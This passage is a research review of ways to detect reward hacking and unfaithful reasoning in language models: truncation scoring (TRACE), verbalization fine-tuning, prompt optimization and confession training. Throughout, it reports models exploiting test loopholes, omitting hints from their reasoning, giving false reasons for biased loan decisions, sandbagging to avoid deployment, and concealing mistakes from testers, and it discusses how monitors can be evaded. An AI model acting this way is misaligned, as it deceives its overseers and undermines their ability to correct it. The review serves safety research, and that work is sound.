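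The procedure starts from a complete chain of thought and cuts it at successive fractions, such as 10%, 20% and so on. At each cut, the tester adds markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so the model has to answer immediately. On mathematics problems Wang and colleagues sampled five answers per cut and averaged their rewards. On programming tasks they took one program and usually counted the share of tests it passed. If $\bar R(p)$ is the average reward after a fraction $p$ of the reasoning, then

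$$\text{TRACE score} = \int_0^1 \bar R(p)\,dp,$$

which is the area under the curve of reward against fraction.

Suppose two models answer the book problem, one by working it out and one by copying the problem number. With invented rewards for five answers at each of six cuts, the results might be:

| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
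| Cheating run | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.26 for the honest run. The final 1.0 counts half because it is at the end of the curve. The cheating run's area is 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.92. Both runs end with the same answer and reward, and their text may be equally plausible.

Wang and colleagues set TRACE's threshold at the model's average score before reinforcement learning, assuming the model was not cheating then. If that average were 0.40, TRACE would flag the second run but not the first. If the model already exploited hints before training, the threshold would be higher and later cheating would be harder to detect.

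Because TRACE tracks the reward, it can catch a cheat whose answer keeps changing. In one experiment, the program that checked the answers accepted any negative number. The model had to find a coefficient whose true value is 40. Its forced answers at successive cuts included −10, −40 and −32, each of which earned the full reward. In its written reasoning, the model eventually calculated 72, and it then answered −80.

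### Results on planted loopholes

Wang and colleagues trained small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, to exploit four loopholes, two in mathematics and two in programming. In mathematics, either the problem number gave away the answer or the checker accepted negative numbers. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution and an instruction to admit to using it, or the checker accepted any program containing the word `else`.

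To identify the cheats, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one, or scored the answer again with a checker that had no loophole. One model trained on the numbered problems got 75.2% right with the correct number in front, 19.6% with no number and 1.3% with a wrong number. A model trained without the loophole got about 27% in all three cases, so learning to cheat had also left the first model worse at mathematics.

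TRACE was compared with a language model that read the chain of thought. This model had 72 billion weights for mathematics and 32 billion for code. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a method misses cheats or raises false alarms.

| Loophole | Models tested | Text monitor | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem number is the answer | 4 | 0.52–0.76 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Checker accepts negative numbers | 4 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.88–0.96 |
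| Prompt contains the program | 2 | 0.05–0.16 | 0.59–0.65 |
| Checker accepts `else` | 1 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

F1 depends on how common cheating is, but both detectors judged the same answers, so TRACE's lead is real. The abstract reports a gain of over 65% in mathematics, but average F1 across the eight mathematics comparisons rises from 0.60 to 0.91, a gain of about 51%. On code, TRACE is better than a very poor monitor but still makes many errors. A fourth code comparison was impossible because the smallest model learned to exploit the `else` loophole without writing any reasoning, so there was nothing for TRACE to cut or for the monitor to read.

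TRACE also helped find a loophole without advance knowledge of it. In a run where only about a quarter of the mathematics problems gave away the answer, the researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The language model identified the hint in the problem numbers, but it failed to do so when the researchers grouped the responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead. They expect real loopholes to be subtler.

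*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested TRACE while cheating was still spreading through training, and the results were less favourable. TRACE's F1 was about 0.6 on code and on multiple-choice logic questions, and at most 0.53 in the early steps of mathematics training. The paper's own method computes how each response would change the model's weights if the model trained on it. It sorts the responses into two groups by those changes, and a language model inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the cheats. This method reached an F1 of about 0.8 on code and logic. Wang, Pham and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their figure for TRACE on code agrees with the original one.

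TRACE requires the scoring procedure, the raw chain of thought and the ability to cut the reasoning short and make the model continue from there. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, removed the first requirement by comparing each forced answer with the model's final answer. They gave a small model 50 school arithmetic problems, with and without the answer in the prompt. The model settled on its final answer after a median of 73% of its reasoning when the prompt didn't contain the answer, and 3% when it did. The method takes dozens of extra short answers per response, which is manageable for an audit but a heavy computing load for continuous monitoring.

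Using the TRACE score as a penalty in training would probably ruin it as a way to detect cheating. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they expect a model trained this way to learn to cheat only after completing its full chain of thought. OpenAI's coding agent adapted in much the same way to a penalty on its written thoughts.

### Honest answers can also come early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire and Harvard University, looked for early answers in models that were not cheating. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each model's final choice from only the first part of its reasoning. They used three methods. The first was to force an answer, as TRACE does. The second was to have a language model read the reasoning so far and identify which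 answer, if any, it pointed to. The third was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final choice from the model's activations.

On MMLU, a broad test that mainly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, while the reader of the text could identify the answer only later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in the eventual answer before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

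The probe's advantage over the reader was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers compared how quickly the accuracy of each rose as more text became available. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did. For GPT-OSS, the difference shrank less, from 0.435 on MMLU to 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

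The researchers call reasoning "performative" when it continues as if the answer were still open. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account of the work, makes clear that the word does not imply deceit. Not all the deliberation was for show. On MMLU, steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation appeared less than half as often in runs where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout.

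TRACE has trouble distinguishing an honest model that remembers an answer from a model that copies it from the prompt, because both can earn their reward without any of their reasoning. The probe has the same limitation, since it predicts which answer the model will give but not where that answer came from.

### Influences that need no reasoning

Someone reading a model's reasoning can also miss influences that nobody planted as a loophole. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models tasks containing an irrelevant detail that tended to shift the answer. For example, a user choosing between flights might remark that one airline has a poor labour record, or a patient describing symptoms might mention that Mercury is in retrograde. In another version of each task, they used the prompt to instruct the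 model to act on the detail and hide that it had.

The monitor, built on GPT-5, was given the detail to look for. The table shows how often it detected the influence when the answer or rating had shifted.

| Task | Order to use the detail and hide it | Detail without an order | Detail plus an instruction to stay on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and poems | 68% | 57% | 25% |
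| Hard exam questions | 60% | 5% in six models, 75% in Grok 3 Mini | not tested |
| Choice of programming library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

In the exam task, the detail was a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to earlier example questions. Following it changed 10% to 34% of the models' answers, and all but one of the models almost never mentioned it.

A model ordered to hide something often reasons about the order in writing, but a passing remark can change its choice without any such reasoning. The last column shows why developers should be careful about telling a model to concentrate on price, timing and convenience. In everyday choices, this instruction hardly reduced the remark's effect but removed most of the evidence of it from the text. The results for Claude models are less certain because the monitor saw only summaries of their reasoning.

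Truncation would probably not help much here. Picking a flight takes little reasoning with or without the remark, and there is no correct answer to score.

### When cheating is not the easier option

TRACE works only if dishonest answers come earlier than honest ones, but on easy tasks both come early. In the invented example, an honest model that knew the answer at once would score 1.0, higher than the cheat. Shen and colleagues found early answers in both conditions on easy problems. Wang and colleagues found that models relied less on their reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, probably because they could guess from the available answers. TRACE would probably also fail on the leap-year bug, since a capable agent could write the correct fix about as quickly as it could empty the test.

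Conversely, TRACE could miss a cheat when the exploit is hard. OpenAI's agent once turned compiled files back into readable code to find a solution, which may well take as much reasoning as writing the missing function. Such a cheat could earn its reward only late in the reasoning and so get a low TRACE score.

Reading the text works better when a shortcut takes some work to exploit. Wang and colleagues disguised the hint in a mathematics prompt as a calculation, for example by writing 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn to exploit it, but all of them eventually did. The 72-billion-weight monitor caught 65% of the cheats when the hint was plain, 90% when it took one step to decode and 96% when it took three. A developer could therefore use TRACE for shortcuts that take little effort and a text monitor for those that take more.

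Duzan and Stickland also tried making the influence harder to act on. They replaced the remark about an airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, so that the model had to connect an airline to its contractors and the contractors to a fine. On everyday choices, the share of shifts detected rose from 12% to 51%. Six links were enough to make most models reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen.

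That difference suggests that the most serious threat to TRACE is a model that can solve hard problems without writing. Lanham and colleagues had seen an early version of this. On seven of their eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. Boppana and colleagues found that the largest DeepSeek model settled its MMLU answers earlier than smaller models trained to imitate it.

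A tester can check for this by removing the loophole and asking each question twice, once with reasoning and once without. TRACE is informative on questions where accuracy falls sharply without the reasoning, and there will be fewer of these as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

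## Verbalization fine-tuning, which trains a model to name its shortcuts

TRACE is useful because models often leave their shortcuts out of their reasoning. Anthropic's April 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* measured how often this happens by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 exam questions that contained a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. In cases where Anthropic confirmed that the model had used the hint, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's did 39% of the time. For a more troubling group of hints, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

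The researchers then trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reward for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the training set-ups it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead. In a separate experiment, they rewarded an earlier version of the model for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems. That version began to mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. Anthropic cautions that its test questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that harder tasks might require a model to write out more of a shortcut.

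Even when a decision does depend on the written reasoning, the text may not give the real reason for it. In *Do Models Say What They Learn?*, Arditi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to approve loans for all Canadians and reject all Americans. It followed this rule about 99.5% of the time but never gave nationality as a factor. For one Canadian who spent slightly more than he earned, it wrote that the deficit was too small to be a major concern. When the researchers kept the reasoning but switched the nationality in the prompt, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the text was helping to produce the recommendations even though it gave a false account of them. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

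### Writing the admission into the reasoning

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to get a model to disclose its shortcuts by training it before it learned to cheat. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), uses examples of reasoning that openly attribute an answer to a hint.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They took seven cues from earlier studies and pointed each one at a wrong answer. The cues included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and a short Python function that accepted only one option. The fine-tuning used only two of the seven, a black square beside one option and a wrong "initial answer" that they had forced the model to give.

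The model answered each question with and without a cue, and the researchers turned the results into training examples:

- If the cue changed the answer and the reasoning did not mention it, they took the reasoning from the version without the cue. Claude Sonnet 4 then made small edits so that the text acknowledged the cue and ended with the wrong answer.
- If the cue changed the answer and the reasoning already said so, they kept the text as it was. Llama almost never produced such a text.
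- If the answer stayed the same, they paired the cued question with the reasoning from the version without the cue, so that the model would not learn to blame a cue that had no effect.

The edited responses started from the uncued reasoning because a cue often distorts the model's argument as well as its answer. In one example, the question was whether a state could boycott companies that did business with Cuba. Without a cue, the model reasoned that the state was intruding on foreign policy and chose C. The edited version kept most of this reasoning, added that the model's initial response had pointed to B, and gave B as the answer.

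After the fine-tuning, Turpin and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with a faulty reward that depended only on the model's answer, not its reasoning. On 90% of the questions, the prompt contained one of the seven cues, and the model earned the reward only by giving the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. The other 10% had no cue, and the correct answer earned the reward.

They put two other versions of the model through the same reinforcement learning. One had received no special training. The other had undergone bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which teaches a model to ignore cues. BCT trains the model to answer a cued question with the reasoning it wrote for the same question without the cue, including when the cue had changed its answer.

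### What the percentages count

To find out whether a cue had influenced an answer, the researchers moved it to a different wrong option and checked that the answer followed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which knew what the cue was, then judged whether the reasoning had relied on it openly. The main measure was the share of all responses to cued questions that were unverbalized hacks:

$$\text{undetected rate} = (1 - \text{mention rate}) \times \text{rate of following the cue}.$$

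The table gives averages for the five cues not used in fine-tuning. The "about 11%" for VFT is calculated from the two figures below it.

| | No special training | BCT | VFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before reinforcement learning** | | | |
| Responses that follow the cue | 10% | 2.5% | about 11% |
| Share of those that mention it | 8% | 4% | 43% |
| Undetected hacks, out of all responses | 9% | 2.5% | 6% |
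| **After reinforcement learning** | | | |
| Responses that follow the cue | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Share of those that mention it | 11% | 1% | 94% |
| Undetected hacks, out of all responses | 88% | 99% | 6% |

The mention rates cover only responses in which the model cheated, while the undetected rates cover every response to a cued question. Dividing the undetected rate by the share of cheats that go unmentioned therefore gives the overall cheating rate. After reinforcement learning, this is 99% for the untreated model (0.88/0.89) and about 100% for both BCT (0.99/0.99) and VFT (0.06/0.06). In 1,000 cheating responses, the untreated model mentions the cue about 110 times, the BCT model about 10 times and the VFT model about 940 times.

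VFT exposed the model's cheating but did not reduce it. The share of responses to cued questions in which the model cheated rose from about 11% before reinforcement learning to nearly 100% after it, while the rate of undetected cheating was 6% both times. A developer who tracked only the undetected rate would have missed the increase.

In a summary for the company Scale AI, Siegel and Turpin describe this as asking for transparent behaviour instead of perfect behaviour. That is reasonable only if someone acts on what the model reveals. Turpin and colleagues suggest repairing the faulty reward and training again, or discarding responses that mention a shortcut. Discarding responses would help little in their experiment, because nearly all of the roughly 60 left from each 1,000 would be undetected cheats. Repairing the reward is much more promising, since even a handful of admissions could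 reveal the fault. This is also why BCT's result is worse than the untreated model's. For three of the five cues, the BCT model never mentioned the cue after reinforcement learning, so a developer reading its reasoning would have found no sign of the fault.

### Why the admission has to come first

Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that a model already produces some of the time. Before this training, about 0.8% of the untreated model's responses both followed a held-out cue and mentioned it (8% of 10%), compared with about 4.5% of the VFT model's. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared eight attempts at each question. If hacks were spread evenly across questions, a group of eight would contain at least one acknowledged hack 31% of the time with VFT and 6% of the time without it. More than half of the untreated model's groups would contain a silent hack, so the hacking that the reward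 reinforced was usually silent.

This still doesn't explain why the mention rate rose to 94% after fine-tuning had brought it to 43%. Hacks earn the same reward whether or not they mention the cue, but responses that mentioned it were much more likely to be hacks. When a cue had no influence on the VFT model, the model wrongly claimed an influence in its reasoning only about 3% of the time. Combined with the other averages, this means that responses followed the cue about 63% of the time when they mentioned it and about 6% of the time when they didn't. Early in training, the reward would therefore have favoured mentioning the cue, even though the reasoning itself wasn't scored. Turpin and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that already discusses cues can more easily learn the hack by reasoning about it openly.

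BCT failed because reinforcement learning rewarded the opposite behavior. BCT had trained the model to ignore cues, which produced the lowest undetected rate before reinforcement learning, but ignoring cues then earned no reward on 90% of the questions. The VFT model could earn the full reward while still mentioning cues. A penalty for bad thoughts, like the one OpenAI gave its coding agent, would probably have stopped it from mentioning them.

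Admissions can become less informative during reinforcement learning even when nothing penalizes them. After VFT, most admissions named both the answer that the cue suggested and the answer that the evidence supported. After reinforcement learning, most were reduced to sentences such as "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." This is enough to alert a monitor, but it no longer reveals what the model would have answered without the cue. Training also included a small penalty for drifting from the model's earlier way of writing, which helped keep the sentences well formed. A reward for shorter reasoning might shorten the admissions further, though the study did not test this.

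VFT breaks the strict rule against training on a chain of thought, but it gives the model less reason to hide its misconduct because its training examples depend on tests of the model's behaviour. If moving or removing a cue changes the answer, the training text includes the cue's influence, so the model cannot match the text by leaving it out. The method is less safe against shortcuts that researchers do not know how to add and remove. It could teach a model to report familiar hints but omit its other reasons, which would make its reasoning look more trustworthy than it is.

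### When the model mentions too much

A model that always claims to have used a hint would score well on undetected hacks, but its admissions wouldn't show which responses the hint had influenced. Turpin and colleagues therefore also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influenced responses that mention the cue and the share of uninfluenced responses that do not. Guessing at random would score 50%. On the held-out cues, the VFT model scored 68% before reinforcement learning, rose to 77% during it, and fell to 57% late in training. If the model mentioned the cue in 94% of influenced responses by then, a score of 57% implies that it also mentioned the cue in about 80% of uninfluenced ones.

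Very few responses were still uninfluenced by that stage, and a model that cheats every time should admit it in every response. The researchers expect this problem to fade when training data contains a more realistic mix of honest and dishonest work. But the model also claimed to be influenced on questions without any cue. In one economics answer, it wrote that its "data indicates that the correct answer should be about the interest rate", and in another it claimed to be biased towards one of the first options. The second claim might be true, because language models can favour options by their position, but a monitor that looks for admissions could flag either answer.

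In a further experiment, the researchers left three cues out of both stages of training, and VFT still reduced undetected hacks. After learning to exploit the other four cues, all the models also followed these three more often, in 68% to 72% of responses. Undetected hacks made up 15% of the VFT model's responses, compared with 63% for the untreated model and 66% for the BCT model. This is encouraging for catching unexpected shortcuts, but the three cues resembled those used in training, since they were also statements or markings in the prompt that pointed to an answer. One was a false answer to the same question among the worked examples, which is not very different from an answer hidden in metadata.

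On questions without cues, VFT lowered the model's accuracy modestly, from 73% to 70%. After reinforcement learning, the VFT model scored 63%, compared with 65% for the untreated model and 60% for the BCT model, so the faulty reward reduced accuracy more than the fine-tuning did.

All of these results come from one small chat model answering multiple-choice questions. The judge was also told which cue to look for, and it accepted admissions that left unclear whether the model would have given the same answer without the cue. A developer who did not know about a hack would have to recognise the admission without being told what to look for.

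Turpin and colleagues also identify a drawback for harder tasks. If a hack requires planning, a model may have to write about it even without VFT. Training the model to discuss shortcuts could then lead it to explore some it would not otherwise have found. A coding agent working on the leap-year bug, for instance, might be more likely to notice that it can edit the test file if it has learned to remark on weaknesses in its tests.

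### Larger models and code

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tried VFT on gpt-oss-120b, a model about fifteen times as large. Hase and Potts scored a monitor with the g-mean, the square root of the measure that Guan and colleagues use. VFT raised the g-mean by 5 points, and their own method raised it by 27.

Their method tests whether the reasoning lets someone predict what the model would do in a different situation. The model answers a question with a cue and then without it. A second model, the simulator, receives the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer, and tries to predict the model's answer to the question without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, a copy of the original model rewrites the reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the rewritten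 reasoning and less likely to produce the original, whereas VFT trains only on good examples.

In one test, the model had to judge whether a woman was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving. The user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered "no" and justified it as its own moral view. After training, it gave reasons for answering "yes", but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". A reader could now tell that the user's opinion had decided the answer.

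On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Larger models gained more than small ones from the same training. But the improvement barely extended to cues that argue against an answer, such as a false note that an option is incorrect. One model's g-mean rose from 34% to 72% on ordinary cues but only from 53% to 57% on these. Hase and Potts note that language models often handle negation badly.

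Another of their experiments shows how much such methods depend on the model knowing which cue to describe. The researchers trained the model to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue that was not in the question. At test time, the model had to guess which cue to discuss, and a wrong guess didn't help the simulator. A model trained this way can comment on a suspicious feature in the question, but has trouble when it doesn't know which of its reasons needs explaining.

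The comparison did not fully replicate VFT, because Hase and Potts did not follow either method with reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. In the original study, the mention rate rose from 43% to 94% during that stage. The 5-point gain suggests that the fine-tuning alone may do little for a larger model. No one has yet tested whether either habit would survive training with a faulty reward in such a model.

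*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses different methods on a task closer to real programming work. A model had to repair faulty code and was rewarded only for passing tests it could see. It could fix the code or write a lookup table, which lists the expected output for each visible test. For the date function, this would mean returning 2 for the tested pair of dates without accounting for leap years. Under every form of training, the model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%.

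After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never mentioned the lookup table in its reasoning, possibly because copying visible outputs into a table takes hardly any planning. Several altered forms of training aimed to make the answer depend more on the written reasoning. All but one led the model to describe the strategy in its reasoning, but none eliminated the cheating.

### Storing the strategy in the prompt

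VFT leaves the learned strategy in the model's weights and relies on the model to report it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) instead leave the weights unchanged and improve the model's reward by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. Whatever the model learns therefore has to be somewhere in that text.

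The tool is an existing prompt optimizer called GEPA. The model attempts many tasks under a starting prompt, and a reward function scores the results. A second language model reads the attempts and their scores and proposes better instructions. GEPA repeats the process and keeps the prompts with the highest scores. If cheating raises the score, the second model should detect this and write an instruction to cheat.

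Biddulph and Carroll tested this on three tasks with faulty rewards. In the first, half of the MMLU questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for giving that answer, much as in the Anthropic study. In the second, the model built chains of related words and criticised its own work, and it could get a higher reward by hiding flaws from the grader. In the third, simulated users described delusional beliefs, and the model got a higher reward for agreeing with users who had previously trusted AI advice uncritically and for correcting those who had been sceptical.

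In this third task, one optimized prompt told the model to check the user's history for signs such as consulting doctors or lawyers, then debunk the belief if the user was a "skeptic" and validate it if the user was a "believer". Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated the two groups differently. On all three tasks, a large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack, and did so more consistently than the reasoning of trained models that hacked at similar rates. The comparison somewhat favours GEPA, because the researchers deliberately chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning.

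A prompt is also easier to check and correct than a chain of thought. A person can read one set of instructions before the system goes into use, while a monitor has to read new reasoning for every task and may miss a strategy that appears only on rare inputs. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions to cheat from the prompt, the faulty reward generally fell, performance on the intended task improved, and cheating became less common. VFT offers no comparable way to remove a hack once the model has learned it.

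Deleting the obvious instructions did not always fully remove the hack. One prompt still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". This description made the model more likely to copy the answer from a hint in the form of a fake script, though it is not an instruction to cheat. Another prompt kept an instruction to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. A careful reader might find such phrases odd, but would probably need to run the model to learn their effect.

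GEPA also records only what the optimization changed. In an early version of the word task, the model often omitted the requested self-criticism before any training, so the optimized prompt did not need an instruction to omit it. The researchers had to strengthen the original instructions before GEPA could reveal that the reward encouraged the omission.

GEPA's other weakness is that it learns less than reinforcement learning. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as the trained model, so GEPA is a poor replacement for ordinary training when performance matters. A developer could still run it on a task before training and fix any loopholes the prompt describes, though this might miss hacks that only reinforcement learning would find. Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap in reward by showing GEPA examples of work from a model already trained on the task. This helped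 even when they withheld that model's chain of thought, so GEPA may be able to describe some of a model's learned strategies when the model's own reasoning is missing or unreadable.

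## Confessions, a separate report rewarded only for honesty

Verbalization fine-tuning puts a model's admission inside its chain of thought, so the reward that strengthens the cheating also shapes the admission. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the admission separately. After answering, the model writes a separate confession about how well the answer followed its instructions. A judge scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never changes the reward for the answer. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, by Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the full account.

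### Two texts and two rewards

The developer requests a confession by sending the model a system message once it has finished its answer. The confession has three parts:

- a list of the instructions, constraints and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
- an analysis of whether it met each one
- a list of ambiguities and difficult judgement calls

An honest confession about the leap-year bug would list "correct the function" as a goal, mark it as not met, and cite the line in the test file that now prints "passed".

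If $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer and $c$ the confession, the two rewards are

$$R_{\text{answer}} = T(x, y), \qquad R_{\text{confession}} = H(x, y, c).$$

$T$ combines the usual measures, such as correctness, style and safety. $H$ measures only how complete and accurate the confession is. The training algorithm applies $T$ to the answer and $H$ to the confession. OpenAI's earlier coding agent, by contrast, had a single reward that fell whenever the agent wrote down a plan to cheat.

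The judge that computes $H$ is another language model, and it does not need a prior label for whether the answer broke a rule. Developers can therefore train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as on tests designed to induce rule-breaking.

### Why admitting a cheat can pay

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the method to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning himself in and also keep what he gained. They imagine a programming problem so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling them. Suppose also that the judge accepts an accurate confession 80% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. If each success earns 1, the expected rewards are:

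| What the model does | Answer | Confession | Total | Total if admitting a cheat cancelled the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and reports accurately | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

Because the confession is rewarded separately from the answer, a model that has cheated gets more reward by admitting it. If admitting it cancelled the answer's reward, the model would get more by denying it. The answer itself still earns more reward when the model cheats than when it works honestly, so confession training provides no incentive to stop cheating.

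The judge doesn't have to be very good. If it accepts true admissions with probability $a$ and false denials with probability $d$, admitting to cheating earns more reward on average than denying it whenever $a > d$. The argument therefore assumes that telling the truth is easier than convincing the judge of a lie. Barak and colleagues think this usually holds because a model that cheated deliberately can supply the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones.

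That is plausible for an emptied test but much less plausible for a copied fix, because a judge that sees only the request, the patch and the confession has little evidence of where the patch came from. Suppose the judge notices an unmentioned copy 2% of the time but wrongly rejects a true account of one 10% of the time, perhaps because the account is complicated. The model then earns 0.98 on average for staying silent and 0.90 for confessing. It could also confess a few trivial faults and omit the serious one, and a judge that missed the omission would accept the report as complete. Giving the judge the agent's full action log, or more computing time than the model had, would make such omissions riskier.

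### What the tests found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, using relatively little computation and data. It then tested the model on tasks that differed from the training tasks and were designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it had nothing to confess. If it had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have left 11% of its violations unconfessed.

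*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more detail. There were 12 evaluations, covering instruction following, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's rules), factual accuracy and an impossible programming task. In 11 of them, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. Five evaluations tested for hallucination, meaning that the model presents invented information as fact:

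| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer did not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations. The four shares add up to 95.3%, but even if every missing case were an unconfessed hallucination, the rate would be 84%. False confessions are a bigger problem, because the model confessed to a hallucination in about 21% of the answers that had none. If only 2% of answers contained a hallucination, as might happen in ordinary use, about 8% of the confessions would be true. The tests provoked hallucinations far more often than that, and the false-confession rate might be lower on easier questions.

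The most direct test of the payoff argument used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the same judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right, and the judge increasingly accepted wrong answers. But in one confession, the model reported that it had not followed the word counts and that its first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. By the end of training, it confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

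This is good evidence that a model can exploit a judge in its answer while becoming more candid with the same judge in its confession. But this test strongly favours confession, because a wrong word count is easy to verify once someone points to the sentence. OpenAI also did not repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the reward caused.

In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues asked a separate judge to classify confessions from before and after training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the model seldom accused itself falsely even before training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to identify the behaviour as a failure to meet a goal and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. This improvement could reflect more careful checking as much as greater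 honesty.

Results on one evaluation seemed to get worse after training. It tested for sandbagging, or performing badly on purpose, by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to avoid exceeding the threshold. A developer would learn what the model did but not why, and the motive is more worrying here.

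The only independent replication found so far is weak evidence. Abhishu posted it on the forum LessWrong, whose moderators rejected it for insufficient quality. It used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on the same kind of word-count task. The model did not discover the labelling trick during training, so the prompt asked it to label each sentence with its word count, and it usually wrote the number the task required. Its confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, although by the end it met the word counts in only 10% of its texts. A program scored the confessions by counting the words, so the scoring used better evidence than OpenAI's did. Honesty survived moderate pressure from the system prompt, but under an explicit jailbreak only about 3% of confessions about failed texts were honest.

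### Cheats that the model does not recognise

OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Abhishu's results suggest the same. When he told models without confession training to number every word before they confessed, most of the false reports disappeared. Better checking can correct such mistakes, but it won't help if the model knows the facts and doesn't consider its behaviour a violation. For example, an agent might special-case the one date that the test uses and consider this a reasonable fix.

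OpenAI's error analysis of GPT-5 Thinking may not hold for newer models, which may fail to confess for reasons other than confusion. In September 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reported OpenAI's disclosure that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly left instructions for its future iterations on how to conceal mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. These incidents did not involve confessions, so they don't show that the method would have failed.

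A confession is also limited by what the developer asks for. Barak and colleagues note that a chain of thought may reveal a problem nobody knew to look for, but a model might answer every question in a confession honestly without mentioning it. They gave confessions to a monitor on the tests that Guan and colleagues had developed. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions improved its score on some tests. Many of these tests measure whether a hint influenced the answer, which is not necessarily a violation, so Barak and colleagues expect tests of reward hacking to give a fairer comparison.

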